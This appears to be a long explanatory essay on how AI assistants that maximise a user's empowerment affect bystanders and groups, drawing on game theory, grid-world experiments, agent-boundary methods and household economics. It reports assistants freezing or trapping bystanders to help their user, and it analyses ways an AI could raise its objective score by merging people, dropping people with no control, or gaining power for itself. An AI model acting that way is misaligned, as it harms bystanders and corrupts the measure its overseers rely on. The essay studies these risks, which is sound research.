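Steiner also holds that two people can never have the same fully specified freedom at the same time. He writes that the tennis players Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but could not both have been free to win. The review replies that each player was free to concede a match between them, since neither was stopping the other, even though they could not both concede it.

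So Steiner's law needs a limit on how many freedoms people can have together, but he has shown only a limit on how many actions can happen together. When the car keys are on the hook and nobody is about to leave, each of the three residents is free to take the car, which makes three freedoms but only one possible trip. A house rule reserving the car for its owner would reduce the number of freedoms without adding any trips. The amount of freedom in a group can therefore depend on its property rules.

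Control measured in bits isn't constant either. When the home changes from "all must agree" to a separate switch for each room, every resident gains 1 bit, but the household acting together loses 1 bit.

Once people are using all of what they share, one person can gain control only if another loses some. For example, if two residents share the staircase lamp under a rota that leaves no time unused, lengthening one resident's turn shortens the other's.

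### Power in games that somebody has to lose

Jacob Stavrianos proved a more exact result about contests. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a forum post from 2021 written under the mentorship of the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, starts from a quantity spelled in capitals to separate it from the ordinary word. Like individual power, it concerns how well someone could do at a range of goals:

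A player's POWER is the best expected reward the player could get for each goal they might have, given how everyone else plays, averaged over those goals.

The theorem applies to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. In such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player, whatever their goal, could do better by changing only their own strategy.

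A player's POWER is at least the reward they expect from their current strategy, because the best available strategy is never worse than the current one. The players' expected rewards add up to c, so their POWER adds up to at least c. Any excess comes from players who could do better by changing strategy.

Stavrianos illustrates this with chess. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and ties count as wins for Black, so c is 0. If two beginners both play so badly that good play would beat either of them, each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If one beginner then learns a strategy that always wins, the opponent can no longer exploit that player's mistakes, so the opponent's POWER falls to −1 and the total falls to 0. The learner's own POWER stays at 1, because it was already calculated from the learner's best play.

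Much of what assistants do for people in a contest raises one person's control by lowering another's. If colleagues compete for one good meeting room and a few of them get software that books it the moment it becomes free, the others lose the openings they used to get when nobody booked it right away. Once everyone has the software, their combined chance of getting the room is the same as before, because there is still only one room.

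The theorem covers only games in which one player's gain must be another's loss. Stavrianos also suggests a broader principle, "power-scarcity", under which one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce other players' POWER, but leaves it for future work. When all players want the same thing, Stavrianos suspects that they can all have their best-case POWER at once. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports only a partial result for that case. The suspicion can't be right at every equilibrium. Suppose two neighbours both want a bridge that neither can build alone. If each expects the other to stay at home, neither gains anything by turning up, and both have low POWER although nobody opposes them.

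One commenter on the original post found the theorem obvious, since better play in a contest leaves the other side less room. Turner replied that he had not believed it at first, because he had expected the total to be constant however people played. He also noted that the theorem leaves out the advantage of committing first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An assistant that can make binding bookings may give its user the same advantage.

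### An assistant for one person in a shared space

Most shared spaces involve both competition and cooperation, so finding out how often helping one person harms another partly requires experiments. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander moves around in the same space. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager's colleagues lose flexibility, which the assistant's objective doesn't take into account.

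They measure control with effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave, and add it up over an episode with a little less weight on later moments. If J is the bystander's total, then

bystander disempowerment = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant.

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever this figure is above 0. In the experiments, the reference assistant chooses its actions at random.

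Yang and colleagues prefer empowerment to a count of the places a bystander can still reach. Suppose an assistant wheels a patient through every room of a clinic on its own timetable. The patient still reaches every room, but their actions no longer affect which room comes next. The count would not fall, but the patient's empowerment would.

Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's. A common example is closing a doorway or corridor to the user's advantage. Suppose the trained assistant takes more of these actions than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least some fixed amount. The bystander loses empowerment overall if the number of extra actions, multiplied by that amount, exceeds everything the bystander gains from the assistant in other ways. For example, if ten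 extra actions each remove at least 0.2 bits and the other gains are at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least half a bit.

This identifies what to count, but it can't predict how often a trained assistant will choose such actions. To study that, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point on reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. The layout generator starts the user in a cramped spot next to boxes, so the user needs help from the start, and tries to keep the other boxes off the bystander's path.

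The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another, labelled "goal inference", to help the user reach the current goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with the random assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Goal inference |
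|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues take the rates of 27 to 96 per cent as evidence that the problem is general. The 96 per cent rate is hard to explain by chance, but the rates near the middle of the range are weaker evidence than they look, because the definition counts any drop, however small. An assistant that slightly raised or lowered the bystander's control at random would disempower the bystander in about half of all layouts, and five of the eight rates are fairly close to half. In the two conditions with the lowest rates, the bystander did at least as well as under the random assistant in about seven layouts out of ten.

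The table gives stronger evidence that the objective matters. The two assistants in each row faced the same layouts. The difference between objectives was within the range of chance for the two weaker bodies but large and statistically significant for the two stronger ones, so the layout alone does not determine whether the bystander loses.

### Why the assistant froze the bystander

The most capable assistant could freeze the bystander for three time steps at any point. Under goal inference, it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress.

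The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander. It estimated the user's options by simulating a few steps in which everyone else moved at random, so it already allowed for a wandering bystander. If this explanation is right, the assistant held back because its forecast was crude, not because it had any regard for the bystander. An assistant that accurately predicted where the bystander was heading might have reason to freeze them.

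A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. Among the empowerment assistants, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move any box instead of only those next to it. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant with more ways to help its user is less likely to pick one that happens to hurt someone else. The same change made almost no difference under goal inference. When the empowerment assistant could also freeze people, the rate fell from 31 to 27 per cent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

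In the layouts with the worst outcomes, the harm took several forms. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never had a goal in that corner.

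In that last layout, whether the assistant counts as disempowering depends on the baseline. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident and lets the bystander out, so an assistant that leaves the box alone is disempowering by comparison. Compared with having no assistant, it takes nothing away from the bystander. Someone who thinks an assistant only has to avoid interfering with bystanders would want a baseline in which the assistant does nothing, and the rates might then be quite different.

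### Adding the bystander to the objective

One remedy is for the assistant to count the bystander's empowerment too. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a conference abstract about caregiving, announced extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The longer paper reports that counting the bystander has a drawback.

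For this test, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned significantly less.

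It makes sense that the user loses some control, since the assistant now spends some of its effort on someone else. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the user was entitled to. A manager who gets fewer meeting rooms because colleagues now get some has lost an advantage that few people would defend. A patient who waits longer for a nurse's robot because it keeps the corridor clear for visitors has a stronger complaint. Yang and colleagues leave open how much weight each person should get and say there is no ground truth about whom to put first.

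A plain sum also gives the weaker party no special protection. And the method requires knowing what actions every bystander can take, which may be unrealistic on a street or in a hospital.

The people in these experiments are programs that follow the shortest path to their goals and never adapt to the assistant, whereas a colleague who kept losing meeting rooms would start booking earlier or complain to the manager. The measure of control covers only a person's position three steps ahead, and it assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random until then. A bystander's measured control would therefore be the same whether an assistant in a doorway was ready to block them or had stopped there by chance. The experiments show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without aiming to, but the percentages apply only to these small grids and cannot serve as estimates for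 homes or offices.

### Other people's actions as noise

Yang and colleagues trained only the assistant. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) let every agent pursue control at once. Their model gives each agent its own receiver, unlike the mast shared by several phones. The receiver is the agent's own future state, and the other agents' actions reach it as noise. Engineers call this an interference channel.

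In the simplest case, with one action and one outcome per agent, the formula reduces to

empowerment = ½ log₂ (1 + s / (n + i)),

where s is the strength of the agent's own effect on its state, n is background noise, and i is the strength of the other agents' effects on that same state. An agent can gain control by becoming stronger, but its strength may be another agent's noise.

Suppose two residents, A and B, have heaters in adjoining rooms with a thin wall between them. Each heater has a strength of 3 in its own room and 2 next door, and the background noise is 1. Control over room temperature, in bits, comes out like this:

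| Change | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both heaters become 100 times stronger | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Only A's heater becomes 100 times stronger | 3.33 | 0.01 |
| Insulation stops heat crossing the wall | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both residents get stronger heaters, most of the extra strength cancels out. When only A gets one, the total rises steeply and B is left with almost nothing. An AI that maximised the total would choose this option. If these figures can stand in for individual power, even Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1 would rank it above changing nothing, because B can lose only half a bit. Insulation helps each resident more than making both heaters a hundred times stronger, and the formula ranks it first.

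Real systems have many actions and outcomes, so Shah and colleagues use an approximation that treats small actions as having proportional effects. Each agent in turn finds its best mix of actions given what the others are doing, and the calculation repeats until no agent would gain by changing its mix.

Their first test used two pendulums, each with a motor at its own hinge, joined at the tips by an elastic cord. Each agent tried to maximise its control over its own angle. An upright pendulum offers a lot of control, because a slight push can send it either way. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing up and stay there while the cord held the weaker one down. When the motors had similar strength, both pendulums could rise together, but each then usually had less control than a dominant pendulum. When both motors were very weak, neither pendulum swung upright.

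The researchers then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum stood up in many cases where it could not have done so alone, and a stronger helper widened the range of cases. The same motor could hold the weaker agent down or lift it, depending on whose empowerment the stronger agent was maximising.

### Flocks that agree and flocks that don't

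The second test used 125 simulated agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' average direction, as in a standard physics model of flocking. Without intervention, the agents soon all head the same way. As they align, their average control over their own direction falls, because the group's pull undoes any turn a single agent makes.

When each agent steered to maximise control over its own heading, the flock formed a band of two streams moving in opposite directions and never settled on a common one. Average empowerment stayed much higher than in the aligned flock. This is another case against conservation, since the population's average control depended on how it moved.

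The measure covers whether an agent could change its direction, not whether it would want to, so it doesn't show that agreement is bad for people. Commuters who all walk towards the station lose little by moving as a crowd. But an AI that maximised each person's empowerment over some shared matter might treat their agreement as a loss and work against it. The result also depends on what the agents try to control. Shah and colleagues note that in earlier simulations, agents that each tried to keep many different views open to themselves formed flocks that stayed together and aligned.

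In a further simulation, 99 agents in a flock of 100 worked to increase the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others lined up with one another and the leader moved against them. The researchers described the group as giving up its own freedom of direction for the leader's. An objective that counted only the leader's empowerment was enough to produce this without coercion. Many AI assistants that all served one owner would have the same kind of objective.

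### When control is rivalrous

The chess theorem and the simulations point to the same few conditions under which raising one party's control lowers another's. One is a bottleneck, such as a corridor, a car at eight in the morning or the only good meeting room. Another is when several people's actions determine one shared outcome and they already use all the control it allows, as with the staircase lamp on a full rota. Unequal strength makes a shared outcome worse for the weaker party, because the stronger party's ordinary activity can leave the other's choices with little effect even when their aims don't conflict.

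Away from these conditions, one person can often gain control without reducing anyone else's. In the simulated flock, agents about 1.8 to 3.5 units apart had about 700 times less direct effect on each other's heading than closer agents did, and the direct effect was negligible at greater distances. Most residents of a city also have little direct effect on each other, so an assistant that helps one of them learn a language or fix a bicycle takes no control from a stranger across town. Indirect effects can still matter, though, since the flock's large-scale pattern arose through chains of neighbours linking agents that never met.

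An assistant can also create or remove rivalry. On the same grids, one objective led an assistant to freeze the bystander and another mostly did not. In the home, a second car key doesn't let both residents make separate trips at eight o'clock, but a calendar that moves one resident's errand to nine lets both drive. Insulation between two rooms likewise lets each be kept at its own temperature. An AI that counts only its user's control has no reason to look for such changes when taking the car or overheating the room next door would serve the user equally well. Counting the bystander's control as well gives it one, which matters most when the assistant is capable enough to choose among many ways of helping.

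## How an AI decides where a group begins and ends

Before an AI can weigh a bystander's control against its user's, its world model must include a list of the parties. The formula for empowerment doesn't supply this list, because it applies equally well to one person's actions and to a whole household's.

How an AI changes a home may depend on how its model groups the residents. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, placed software agents that maximised their own empowerment in a simulated world of blocks. Agents with different bodies changed that world in visibly different ways. An AI that modelled three residents as one body with six hands might arrange the home to suit a body that none of them has.

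The agent boundary defines which actions and states in the model belong to one agent. Moving the boundary can change an AI's score even when everything else stays the same.

### Raising the score by merging people

Suppose three people have 2 bits of power each, and two of them are a couple. The AI's model could list the couple as two units or as one. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this case, but their formula for aggregate power, with ξ = 1, gives these scores:

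| How the model lists the three people | Power of each unit, in bits | Sum of terms | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three persons | 2, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| A couple with 4 bits, and one person | 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| A couple with 2 bits, and one person | 2, 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The couple has 4 bits if the partners' choices never interfere, and might have only 2 if most of their choices concern the same things. Either way, the score goes up even though nobody has gained any control. To reach 1.68 without redrawing the boundary, the AI would have to give each of the three people about 1.26 more bits, or 2.4 times as many goals that they are sure to attain.

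The score rises because the list is shorter. It would rise even if the model gave the couple less power than either partner had alone, as long as the couple had more than 1 bit. A plain total doesn't have this fault, since it stays at 6 bits when the couple has 4 bits and falls to 4 when the couple has 2.

Heitzig and Potham's individualism axiom forbids counting a couple as one person, but a home system receives voices, logins and button presses, which its model has to sort by person. The model could easily treat a couple who share an account as one user. Heitzig and Potham warn that decisions about a world model's level of detail could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so a kind of wishful thinking, and merging the couple into one user would be a good example.

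This can happen without anyone planning it. If one training process adjusts both the world model and the AI's behaviour to raise the score, it will tend to favour models with fewer people in them. A designer can reduce the risk by training the world model only on how well it predicts, and by fixing the list of persons before calculating any score. But the AI might still change the world instead of the model, for example by suggesting that the couple close one of their two accounts to save money.

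### Testing whether something adapts

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by using an objective test to identify agents. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

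One example of the test uses a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter changes one feature at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change, and records whether it chooses differently. The mouse changes its choice if the cheese moves to the left, or if the ice usually carries it the wrong way. The experimenter then makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the procedure records it as the goal.

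The procedure then assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent. This gives a sensible answer for a firm, though it may not match the organisation chart. If the sales team and the factory both adjust to whatever raises the company's profit, they are one agent. If the sales team responds only to its bonuses and the factory only to its own costs, they are two. Pedestrians heading for different places are many agents, but supporters in a stadium who cheer because they all want the same team to win would count as one, although most of them have never met.

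Kenton and colleagues report that their procedure has this fault when a person and a robot assistant pursue the same goal, because it merges them into one agent. They hope that a further condition, on how one agent's decision rules depend on each other, will separate the two. Without a fix, the AI would count any control that the assistant acquired for itself as the person's. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might inadvertently gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. If the model merged the AI with a person, the AI would have a reason to seek that power.

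Where a group begins and ends also depends on how detailed the AI's model is. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, one component predicts the reward from each possible action and another picks the action with the best prediction. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. An AI would face the same choice between one agent and two when modeling an analyst who earns a bonus for accurate forecasts and a manager who follows those forecasts.

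Whether something counts as an agent also depends on how far back in time the model goes. A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. It becomes part of an agent if the model includes its designers, who would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, a firm that lets fixed software set its prices counts as an agent only if the model includes the people who would replace the software.

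The proof that the procedure works assumes that agents always respond optimally and that an experimenter can alter every mechanism in the model. Nobody can repeatedly change what a family's savings will buy to see who adapts. An AI would have to wait for chance events, such as a rent rise, or experiment on simulated families. But whoever wrote the simulation has already decided where those families begin and end.

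### Looking for what persists

A different kind of test needs only observation. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to pick out living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They look for parts of the world that carry information from their own past into their future. If S is the state of the candidate and E the state of its surroundings, two quantities do most of the work:

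information carried forward = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

information flowing in = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

Two people each cook one of two dishes every evening, and all four combinations are equally likely on the first evening. If they are strangers, each keeps cooking their own first dish. If they are a couple, each cooks what the other cooked the evening before.

| | One person: carried forward | One person: flowing in | Both: carried forward | Both: flowing in |
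|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1 bit | 0 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Couple | 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |

Information carried forward doesn't distinguish the couple from the two strangers. Krakauer and colleagues show that it never falls as the boundary widens, so using it alone would favour a boundary around everyone. The inflow does distinguish the pairs, because drawing a boundary around the couple cuts it from 1 bit to 0, while each stranger had no inflow to begin with.

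The proposed rule is to widen the group's boundary until adding members no longer improves the prediction of the individual's future. This excludes strangers if the prediction is about the person the procedure started with. If it is about the whole group, each new member adds something predictable, so the boundary keeps growing.

Krakauer and colleagues expect the method to find individuals at the level of societies. A firm whose routines survive a complete change of staff should count strongly as an individual, while a crowd that disperses in ten minutes should count only weakly if the measurements are an hour apart. But on this account individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others. A worker, her household and her employer might all qualify to some extent, so the designer would still have to choose among them.

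A noticeboard that nobody touches carries information forward perfectly but controls nothing, so the theory needs a further requirement to separate living things from merely physical ones. Krakauer and colleagues describe this requirement as robustness or error correction. The theory also needs a lot of data. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) notes that the measures require joint probability distributions for the system and its environment over time, but a household has only one history.

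Some researchers mark a system's boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of variables between the inside and the outside. Once you know the blanket's state, knowing the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. A household's blanket might consist of its doors, phones and bank accounts. But in a standard causal network every set of variables has a blanket, even the contents of a cupboard, so finding one doesn't show that there is an agent inside it.

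These methods are awkward for groups whose membership changes, because they usually start with a fixed set of variables for each candidate. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani treat agents as patterns in space and time. One example is the "glider" in the Game of Life, a small shape that travels across a simulated grid as cells switch on and off. A pattern acts at a given moment if another pattern could have occupied the same cells, in exactly the same surroundings, and taken a different next step. The steps may differ in the cells' values or in which cells the pattern occupies.

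By analogy, a firm could act by hiring someone, and a family by having a child. But Biehl and Polani had no information measure for actions that change a pattern's extent, so their definition doesn't yet give a growing firm's empowerment. The definition also requires a list of the patterns that count as entities, which a separate criterion has to provide, so whether a crowd can act depends on whether it is on that list.

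### Groups of language models

Software agents make good test subjects because researchers can rerun them at will. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested whether groups of language-model agents were mere collections or integrated wholes. The agents played a guessing game without communicating directly and with very little feedback on the group's performance. In the control condition, the groups' behaviour over time showed strong synergy, but the agents hardly aligned with one another. When the researchers gave the agents personas and told them to think about what the others might do, the agents took on distinct, complementary roles.

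The difference came from the prompts alone. An AI that used such a test to decide which groups to count could therefore create or dissolve a group by adding a line of text. This was a single simple game, but people also respond to instructions, and a home assistant might have a similar effect if it reminded each resident to think about the others.

A further problem arises when two neighbours each use a copy of the same assistant. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that nothing in the content of two exact copies tells them apart, so it uses interventions to measure how separate two individuals are. For example, someone could give one neighbour's copy new instructions and see whether the other copy changes.

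An AI may only need to know when it can safely model a group as one thing. *When Does Interaction Help?* (2026) suggests that this simpler model should respond to inputs and interventions in nearly the same way as a detailed one. Suppose the simpler model's error in predicting a team's performance is at most 0.1 when the members interact and at most 0.2 when they don't. Its estimate of how much interaction helps could then be wrong by up to 0.3, so interaction might do harm even when the estimated benefit is 0.25. Finding a useful simple model with known error limits is still an unsolved problem, according to the paper.

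Even a perfect method for finding a group's boundaries would solve only the prediction problem, because an AI can include a group in its world model without including it in its objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of prior commitments. If that is right, an AI can use one frame for forecasting and another for deciding whose control counts.

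### A test that can drop a person

Tests of agency become dangerous if they are also used to decide which people count. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) sets three conditions for an agent. It must be able to keep itself in a safe state, it must stay recognisable as the same object over time, and its actions must have some effect on the outside, so its empowerment must be above zero. The results depend on what the modeller observes and over what period, and comparisons are valid only when these choices match. An AI therefore could not validly compare a household's empowerment over a year with a resident's over an hour.

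The condition on empowerment is reasonable in the paper's theory of agents. As a rule for whose control to count, though, it would let an AI raise its score, P, by taking away all of a person's control. Suppose one of the three people with 2 bits each falls to 0. If she stays on the list, P drops from 0.42 to −0.58. If the condition removes her because she no longer has any control, P rises to 1.00.

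The adaptation test has the same weakness, because a person whose choices affect nothing she cares about has no reason to adapt. Kenton and colleagues observe that humans can be "manipulable like tools" in some contexts. A person in that position most needs the protection of being counted in the score.

### Registers, declarations and fixed lists

The alternative to detecting groups is to have somebody specify them. The law already does this for many organisations. A company register is public and dated, courts settle disputes about it, and an AI can't easily alter it. It includes firms but leaves out crowds and, usually, couples and households.

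Legal boundaries are drawn for legal purposes, so they can be a poor guide for an AI deciding where a group begins and ends. One business may consist of fifty registered companies, and an AI relying on the company register would count it as fifty groups. In British law, the members of a company are its shareholders, so a list of members can include owners who never visit the factory and omit the people who work there. This is close to the wrong list for measuring empowerment, which starts from the actions people can take.

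Members could instead declare their own groups. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) discusses a philosophical argument that favours this, from a 2009 account of agency on which an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. If an outside agent had to set the boundary, something else would have to set that agent's boundary, and so on without end. Unlike a crowd, a family that decides who belongs to it would meet this condition.

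There are practical advantages as well. Two people who still share a flat know that they have separated, but their logins wouldn't reveal it. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026), which is about smart objects that coordinate with one another, considers boundaries that users set, boundaries that expand with the context, and membership by opting in. In its scenario, objects at a school and in a home have to share observations, and the question is whether to include the library. A wider boundary exposes more private information, but objects within a narrower one may fail to detect patterns that cross it.

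How reliable a declaration is depends on how people make it. The resident who installed the system may declare a household on everyone's behalf, and small children can't declare anything. If a declaration merged two entries into one, the AI would also gain from persuading people to make it, as with the couple's shared account. A designer can remove this incentive by requiring each adult to agree separately and by keeping each person's own entry whatever groups they declare.

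A third option is for the designers to fix the list. Heitzig and Potham do this by giving each human one entry. This seems right for individual people, because no test result, contract or change of account should be able to remove someone. But a fixed list of groups goes out of date as soon as workers found a union or a firm closes, and it gives the designers much influence over which organisations an AI strengthens.

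The best arrangement is probably to use a fixed rule to give every person an entry in the score, and detection methods to help the AI predict what groups will do. Detection errors would make the AI's forecasts worse, but they could not remove anyone from the score. If a designer also wants entries for groups, registers and separate declarations would work better than detection because they leave a record that people can check and contest.

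### People who belong to several groups

Most people belong to more than one group, and some boundary rules handle this badly. Suppose Ana and Ben run a food bank, Ben and Carla run a choir, and Ana has never met Carla. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* assigns everything linked by shared goals to the same agent, so it would treat all three people as one agent because Ben belongs to both groups. The procedure isn't guaranteed to work here, because the case breaks an assumption of the paper's proof, but such cases are common.

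In a town where memberships overlap, links through families, workplaces and sports clubs could join nearly everyone into one group. When ξ is 1, a thousand people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of about −8 if the formula counts them separately, but the town would score 2 if it were counted as a single agent with only 2 bits.

Modellers of organisations have a better way to represent group boundaries. *Towards an ABM on Proactive Community Adaptation for Climate Change* (2025) uses a scheme called Agent/Group/Role, in which one agent can belong to several groups and play a different role in each. The boundary then separates roles rather than people. When Carla signs a cheque as the choir's treasurer, that counts as the choir's action, but when she pays for her own lunch, it doesn't.

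Having several roles doesn't give Carla more time, however. If she has one free evening a week and belongs to a choir, a union and a tenants' association, the model may include her attendance among the possible actions of all three. Each estimate of a group's control is correct on its own, but the groups can't all use that control in the same week. The AI has to check which combinations of actions are possible across all the groups at once. Otherwise it will plan a concert, a strike meeting and a rent protest that all need Carla on the same evening.

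## Whether control given to a household reaches its members

If an AI saves a household money, frees up its evenings or gives it better devices, the household can do more, but some of its members may not be able to. Economists have long studied a similar question because governments that pay benefits to families want to know who ends up controlling the money.

Suppose a couple makes ten spending decisions a month, each between two options. Together they control 10 bits however they divide the decisions, so an AI that measured only the couple's joint control would score every division the same. If each partner makes five decisions, they have 5 bits each, and if one makes eight, they have 8 and 2. If these figures are used as each partner's power, Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1 gives the even division a score of 4 and the uneven one about 1.98.

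### The family as a single decision-maker

The unitary model treats a household as one person with one set of preferences and one budget. Lundberg and Pollak call it the standard economic model of the family in *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage* (1996). Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that a family might reach shared preferences by consensus, while in Gary Becker's version one dominant member's preferences decide. Living in one of these families would be very different from living in the other, but spending data can't be used to tell them apart, as Thomas notes in *Intra-Household Resource Allocation* (1990).

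Both versions imply income pooling, the claim that who receives the money has no effect on how the household spends it. If x is spending on some good, p stands for prices, and y_A and y_B are the partners' unearned incomes, then

x = g(p, y_A + y_B).

If a household pools its income, its spending depends only on the total, so moving 100 a month from one partner's account to the other's should leave every item of spending unchanged. Economists test this on unearned income, such as pensions, rents and gifts, because a change in wages also changes how much income a person gives up for an hour at home, which can alter spending by itself.

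If pooling held everywhere, an AI could predict a couple's behaviour without knowing who controlled what. It also could not help one partner by giving that partner money, because the household would cancel the effect by changing its other spending.

### Bargaining between partners

Other models start from two people with different wishes and ask what each would have if they failed to agree, which economists call the threat point. If U_A and U_B are the partners' levels of well-being, and V_A and V_B are their levels at the threat point, a standard solution chooses the spending that maximises

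(U_A − V_A)(U_B − V_B).

When well-being is simply money to spend, each partner gets their threat point plus half of what the two gain by agreeing.

Manser and Brown (1980) and McElroy and Horney (1981) modeled marriage as bargaining, with divorce as the threat point, meaning the outcome if the spouses fail to agree. Lundberg and Pollak (1993) replied that divorce is not a plausible threat in many marital conflicts. In their "separate spheres" model, spouses who fail to agree stay together without cooperating, a state that Pollak (2007), in *Bargaining Around the Hearth*, calls "harsh words and burnt toast", borrowing another economist's phrase. Each spouse then does what custom assigns to their sex and spends what they personally control.

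Suppose Dina and Omar have 1,200 a month left after bills when they cooperate. If they quarrel but stay together, waste cuts this to 1,000, which includes a child benefit of 100. When Omar receives the benefit, he has 600 during a quarrel and Dina has 400. Agreement adds 200, which they split equally, so Omar ends up with 700 and Dina with 500. If the government pays the benefit to Dina instead, each has 500 during a quarrel and 600 when they agree.

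The payment rule makes no difference if the threat is divorce. Suppose each spouse would have 400 after a divorce. Dina's 400 includes the benefit, which she would receive along with the children under either rule. Each spouse then gets 600 during the marriage, whoever receives the benefit. A reform that changes who receives a benefit can therefore test whether couples pool their income and help show which threat they have in mind.

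Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, from 1988, makes no assumption about threats. It assumes only that the household is efficient, meaning that no other plan would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Such a household acts as if it maximises a weighted sum,

μ U_A + (1 − μ) U_B,

where μ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on partner A's well-being. The weight can depend on prices, on each partner's income and on who controls what. If it never changed, the household would act like a single person and pooling would hold.

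Suppose Dina cares equally about her own spending and about a garden, Omar cares only about his own spending, and each person's well-being rises with the logarithm of spending on each thing they value. The household then spends a share μ/2 of its money on Dina, μ/2 on the garden and 1 − μ on Omar. If Dina's weight μ is 0.4, the household spends 240 of its 1,200 on Dina, 240 on the garden and 720 on Omar. If receiving the benefit raises her weight to 0.5, those amounts become 300, 300 and 600. Someone who saw only the garden bills could tell that the balance between the partners had changed.

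In the model, a household's goals are a mixture of its members' goals, and the mixture depends on who controls the money, the car and the devices. An AI that treats the household as an agent with its own goals could therefore change the goals it was meant to serve, for example by making one partner the administrator of the home.

Households are not always efficient either. Researchers have found that household spending in France and Taiwan is consistent with efficiency, but farm production in Cameroon and Burkina Faso is not. Pollak describes one way efficiency can fail, using the example of a couple choosing which city to live in. A move might raise their joint income but weaken one spouse's position in every later disagreement. That spouse has reason to refuse the move if the other can't credibly promise not to take advantage.

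A home system with a single administrator could create the same difficulty. Suppose it would save Dina and Omar 100 a month, but would let Omar, as administrator, change the division from 600 each to 800 for him and 500 for her. Dina would do better by refusing the system, and the couple would lose the saving. Joint capacity does not reflect this problem because it is defined on the assumption that the partners cooperate. An AI could remove Dina's reason to refuse by giving both partners the same permissions from the start.

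### When the money goes to someone else

Surveys rarely record what each adult in a household consumes. Many tests of whether households pool their income therefore use children's health or clothing as evidence of whose priorities guided the adults' spending.

Thomas analysed more than 25,000 urban households from a Brazilian survey conducted in 1974 and 1975. If households pooled their income, a mother's unearned income should affect the family's health as much as a father's. Instead, a given sum had about 18 times the effect on children's chances of survival when it went to the mother rather than the father, and about 7 times the effect on how much protein the household ate. Thomas could reject equal effects for most of his outcomes. He could not reject them for children's height, and he could reject them for calories only when he allowed the effect of income to vary with its level.

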